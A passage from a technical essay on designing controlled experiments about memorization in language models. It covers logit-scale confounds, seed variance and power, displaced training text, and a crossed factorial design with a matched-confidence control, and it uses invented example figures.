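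Faster learning is part of the intended causal chain if it only makes the model memorize more. But it can also overwrite more of what the model already knew, or change how well the model handles new examples. Agarwala and colleagues saw the latter in image classifiers. Lowering β to 0.3 raised a network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 76.51% with standard training to 77.37%. On a set of smaller photographs, the best β was about 0.01 for one network and about 10 for a version with an extra normalization step. The models trained on the smaller photographs mostly ended up about equally confident, so the researchers attribute the differences in accuracy to how training proceeded rather than to final confidence. These networks learned from scratch and were not language models, so the effect in Memory Dial could be much larger or smaller.

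To test this route, an experimenter can train the α = 0 model at several higher learning rates and record both its memorization and its behaviour. If a higher rate reproduces the change in behaviour without the extra memorization, faster learning is a sufficient explanation. Training a second family in which the learning rate falls as the loss gets sharper would also help. Agarwala and colleagues found that the best rate was proportional to 1/β, so the same nominal rate does not suit every model equally well. There was a similar choice in the goldfish study, between matching models on tokens read and matching them on tokens in the loss. If the results are the same for both families, the choice of learning rate matters little.

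### The same loss with smaller logits

The sharpened loss depends only on the scaled logits, so a model can make it small without large unscaled logits. In the earlier ferry example, a lead of 0.5 over "port" was enough to bring the sharpened loss on "harbour" close to zero. A model trained at the ordinary temperature needs a lead of 5 to reach the same loss. When both models generate text at the ordinary temperature, the one trained on the sharpened loss gives "harbour" a probability of 62% and the other gives it 99%, although both have learned which word comes next.

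In most of Agarwala and colleagues' experiments on the smaller photographs, the scaled logits ended at about the same size at every temperature, so the models trained at low temperatures had smaller unscaled logits. But a short run that starts from an existing language model may end before its logits shrink much, so the experimenter has to measure how confidence changed rather than assume it from the theory.

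Any measure computed from probabilities can react to this change of scale, including the NLL of a passage, its probability of extraction and the variety of sampled text. Greedy decoding does not react if the scale changes equally everywhere, because the most probable token stays the same. Multiple-choice accuracy is less safe than it looks, since many tests multiply the probabilities of an answer's tokens. Take two answers of two tokens each, with only two possible tokens at every position:

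| | Ordinary temperature | Temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 |
| Second answer | 0.90 × 0.26 = 0.23 | 0.75 × 0.37 = 0.28 |

The model picks the first answer at the ordinary temperature and the second at a temperature of 2, with no training in between.

Researchers can control for differences in logit scale by choosing, for each model, the single output temperature that gives the lowest loss on separate held-out text, then recomputing every measure at that temperature. If a difference disappears, it came from the scale of the logits. Zhang and Emami report that calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, did not get worse at higher α. This is reassuring, but an average over many predictions can hide changes on particular kinds of text.

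When the outcome is measured on individual texts, comparing inserted with held-out texts inside each model removes much of the problem. A model's greater speed or confidence affects both groups alike, so a wider gap between them is good evidence that pressure increased memorization. Memory Dial's losses on seen and unseen questions provide this kind of evidence, but its result on output variety does not, because variety is a property of the whole model and has no held-out counterpart.

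### Displaced text and earlier training

Inserted text also replaces other training text. A model trained on 64 copies of each test question differs from one trained on none in how much repetition it saw, how many questions it saw, and how much ordinary text it missed. To isolate repetition, the experimenter can fill the same space in the second model's data with different questions of the same kind, each used once. Both models then miss the same ordinary text and see the same number of questions, counting copies. This comparison slightly understates the effect of repetition, because a model can also retain something from a single exposure.

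In Memory Dial, displacement and earlier training are the same at every α, so they can't create a trend across α. They can still change the size of the trend. If a benchmark question appeared in a model's original training data, the model may need only a few more copies to answer it reliably, so the response to pressure could be steeper than for a new question. A researcher who applied the measured slope to new text would then overestimate the effect of pressure.

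Inserting text written after the checkpoint's release avoids this problem, as Huang and colleagues did with Pythia. Random strings avoid it even more reliably, but a model may not memorize them in the same way as natural text. If the checkpoint's training corpus is public, the experimenter can also search it for earlier copies and test whether the response differs between texts with earlier copies and texts without them.

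### How many seeds a small effect needs

Training the same model twice gives two different results, so part of any difference within a matched family is due to chance. Fixing the seed does not completely remove this variation. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), a paper on optimizers, repeated eight runs with the same settings and nominal seed, and the results differed by up to 0.0029. The paper treats such reruns as a check on repeatability, not as a substitute for new seeds.

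*PolyPythias* (2025) trained Pythia models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten runs per size with the originals. Training mostly progressed very similarly across seeds, but a few runs were outliers. With only one run per condition, researchers could not distinguish such an outlier from an effect of the condition.

Noise from random seeds is probably worse for memorization than for benchmark averages, because tests of memorization often depend on names and other rare words. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far models trained with different seeds disagree about the next token. The models agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare tokens and content words.

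Comparing models that share a seed reduces noise in the measured difference. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on an artificial language improves a 3-billion-parameter model. Over three seeds, the ordinary model's average score was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the extra stage raised it by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The standard deviation of these gains is about 0.12. Ignoring which models shared a seed would raise the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.31, and the same precision would then require about seven times as many seeds. These estimates are rough because they come from only three seeds. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect changed sign between seeds, ranging from −0.3 to +0.9.

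The number of seeds an experiment needs depends on the true effect δ and on σ, the standard deviation of the paired difference from seed to seed. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, it is roughly

$$n \approx 8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 + 2$$

The added 2 accounts for estimating σ from the same few runs. If σ is 1 point, detecting an effect of 2 points takes about 4 seeds, 1 point takes 10, and half a point takes 34. With only three seeds, the average difference must be about 2.5 times its standard deviation to be significant.

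Three seeds agreeing in direction is weak evidence on its own, because a treatment with no effect will still show a gain in all three one time in eight. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) ran the same kind of experiment three times with 154-million-parameter models in several languages. Some setups helped in one run and hurt in another, though the runs differed only by chance.

Running several seeds from one released checkpoint measures how much the later training varies, but the result could still be peculiar to that checkpoint. The PolyPythias runs would let an experimenter start from ten different checkpoints.

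### Larger models and further training

Broad patterns of memorization can carry over from small models to large ones. For example, the memorization profile of the 410-million-parameter Pythia predicted that of the 12-billion-parameter model. Predictions about single texts are less reliable. According to Biderman and colleagues, partly trained checkpoints of a large model are better predictors of what it will finally memorize than smaller, fully trained models are, though neither method is good enough.

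The noise between seeds may also change with model size. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models with different seeds first converge, then diverge, and later slowly converge again. This reconvergence was faster in larger models and never happened in smaller ones. The finding fits the contrast between the unstable results at 154 million parameters and the steady average gain at 3 billion, although the two studies also differed in languages and tests. An effect hidden by noise in a small model might be clear in a large one, and the number of seeds a small model needs is a poor guide to the number a larger model needs.

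A fixed training temperature may affect models of different sizes differently. *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification* (2025) found that the best training temperature for image classifiers depends on the number of features feeding the final layer. Larger language models usually have more of these features, so τ = 0.1 could be closer to the best value for some sizes than for others. An experimenter should repeat the test at several temperatures for each size before comparing slopes across sizes.

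Most people use models that were further trained to follow instructions, and a difference between two base models may not survive that training. In Hubble, ordinary training erased text inserted early in the run, while Duan and colleagues found that Pythia lost and later regained the ability to reproduce some texts without seeing them again. Biderman and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo a model's safety training.

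The obvious test is to give both twins the same further training and measure them before and after. This works fairly well with a fixed set of example answers, but less well with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from ratings of its own sampled answers. If one twin gives less varied answers, the two learn from different answers and no longer receive the same training. The final difference is still an effect of the original pressure, but it also includes the effect of this difference in further training.

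### A crossed design

The controls above can be combined in one experiment. The experimenter collects passages written after the checkpoint's release and randomly picks half of them for insertion. Four models then train from that checkpoint with the same seed, two with the ordinary loss and two with the sharpened loss. In each pair, one model trains on 64 copies of every chosen passage, and the other trains on the same amount of fresh, unrepeated text of the same kind.

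*Challenges in Statistics* says that researchers can use a factorial design to set a treatment and its intermediate variable together if they can manipulate the intermediate variable directly. They can't manipulate memorization directly, but they can choose whether the training data contains repeated text for the model to memorize.

A fifth model isolates the effect of confidence. It is a copy of the model trained with the ordinary loss and no repeats, but all its logits are multiplied by one constant, which requires no further training. The experimenter chooses the constant so that the copy's average confidence on held-out text matches that of the sharpened model without repeats.

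The outcome in this example is accuracy on new reasoning problems when the models sample their answers. All the figures are invented.

| Loss | Inserted passages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None repeated | 50% |
| Ordinary | 64 copies each | 49% |
| Sharpened | None repeated | 45% |
| Sharpened | 64 copies each | 41% |
| Ordinary, with confidence matched to sharpened | None repeated | 46% |

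A family like Memory Dial's contains only the two models with repeated passages. It would show a fall of 8 points, from 49% to 41%, which a researcher might attribute to memorization. But the sharpened loss also lowers accuracy by 5 points when there are no repeated passages. The part of the effect that depends on repeated text is

$$(41 - 49) - (45 - 50) = -3 \text{ points}$$

In the fifth model, changing confidence alone lowers accuracy from 50% to 46%, so confidence could account for 4 of the other 5 points. The remaining point comes from something else about the sharpened loss, such as faster learning.

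The fifth model works like the placebo group in a drug trial. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that a placebo produces the same expectations in patients as the drug but lacks the active ingredient, so comparing the two isolates the ingredient's effect without measuring expectations. This method fails if side effects reveal who got the drug. The matched-confidence model can also fail, because a single constant can match average confidence but not how confidence varies across words. If the sharpened loss mainly changes confidence on rare words, the matched-confidence model will have the wrong confidence on common ones.

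The 3 points can be attributed to memorization only if two more conditions hold. First, the gap between inserted and held-out passages must be wider under the sharpened loss. Otherwise, the extra pressure did not increase memorization of the inserted passages. Second, the side routes must be equally strong with and without repeated text, which they may not be, because repeated errors could produce unusually large gradients. Adding models with 4 and 16 copies would help test this. If memorization is the cause, the effect should be close to zero where the pressure adds no measurable memorization, and grow as that memorization grows. The 5 points also include some memorization, because a model can memorize ordinary text, so the 3 points apply only to the repeated passages.

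If this estimate had a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, detecting a 3-point effect would take about six seeds, or 24 training runs. Zhang and Emami report one to two hours per run for GPT-2 Small, so all 24 would take at most two days on one GPU. A reasoning test would need a more capable model and more time, but the design is still feasible.

### Getting something from an imperfect design

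A developer choosing a loss function can use the total effect of pressure, because the choice brings all of that pressure's effects, including those that don't come through memorization. A claim about memorization depends on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that pressure affects the outcome only through memorization, which researchers can often test. The US draft lottery during the Vietnam War shows how such an assumption can fail. The lottery randomly made some men more likely to be drafted, so researchers have used it to estimate the effects of military service. But a number that made a man more likely to be drafted could also change his life in other ways, for instance by leading him to go to college to avoid the draft.

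Wang, Flores and Flores-Lagunes (2021), in *The Effects of Vietnam-Era Military Service on the Long-Term Health of Veterans*, looked at men who would not have served whatever their draft lottery number. Any effect of the lottery on these men's health must have come through something other than military service. A later version of the paper reports no evidence against the assumption that the lottery affects health only through service. The sharpened model with no repeated text has the same role in the crossed design as these men, but it provides a less clean test because it can still memorize some ordinary text, whereas the men did not serve at all.

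When a side route does exist, an experimenter can still bound its size. *Conscription and Military Service* (2020) studied the lottery's effect on later imprisonment without assuming the exclusion restriction, and calculated a range of possible effects of service rather than a single figure. In the invented example, suppose the controls could show only that side routes account for 3 to 6 of the 8 points. Memorization of the repeated text would then account for 2 to 5 points, an imprecise estimate that still rules out both zero and the full 8.

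Several fat-handed interventions can also be more informative together than any one alone. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, researchers can partly separate the underlying variables with enough sufficiently different interventions of this kind. The reasoning applies to training a language model, although the theorems don't apply directly. Biderman and colleagues cite controlled insertions, the Hubble models and membership tests on Pythia as converging evidence that verbatim memorization takes substantial repetition. A flaw in one of these methods would not easily explain the results of the other two.

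The same approach could test whether memorization harms reasoning. The goldfish loss reduces memorization and removes tokens from the loss, while Memory Dial's loss increases memorization and changes the temperature. If reasoning improved under the first and declined under the second, a single side effect would not easily explain both results. This evidence would be much weaker if both studies scored reasoning with a measure that is sensitive to the model's confidence, because changes in confidence could then affect both results.
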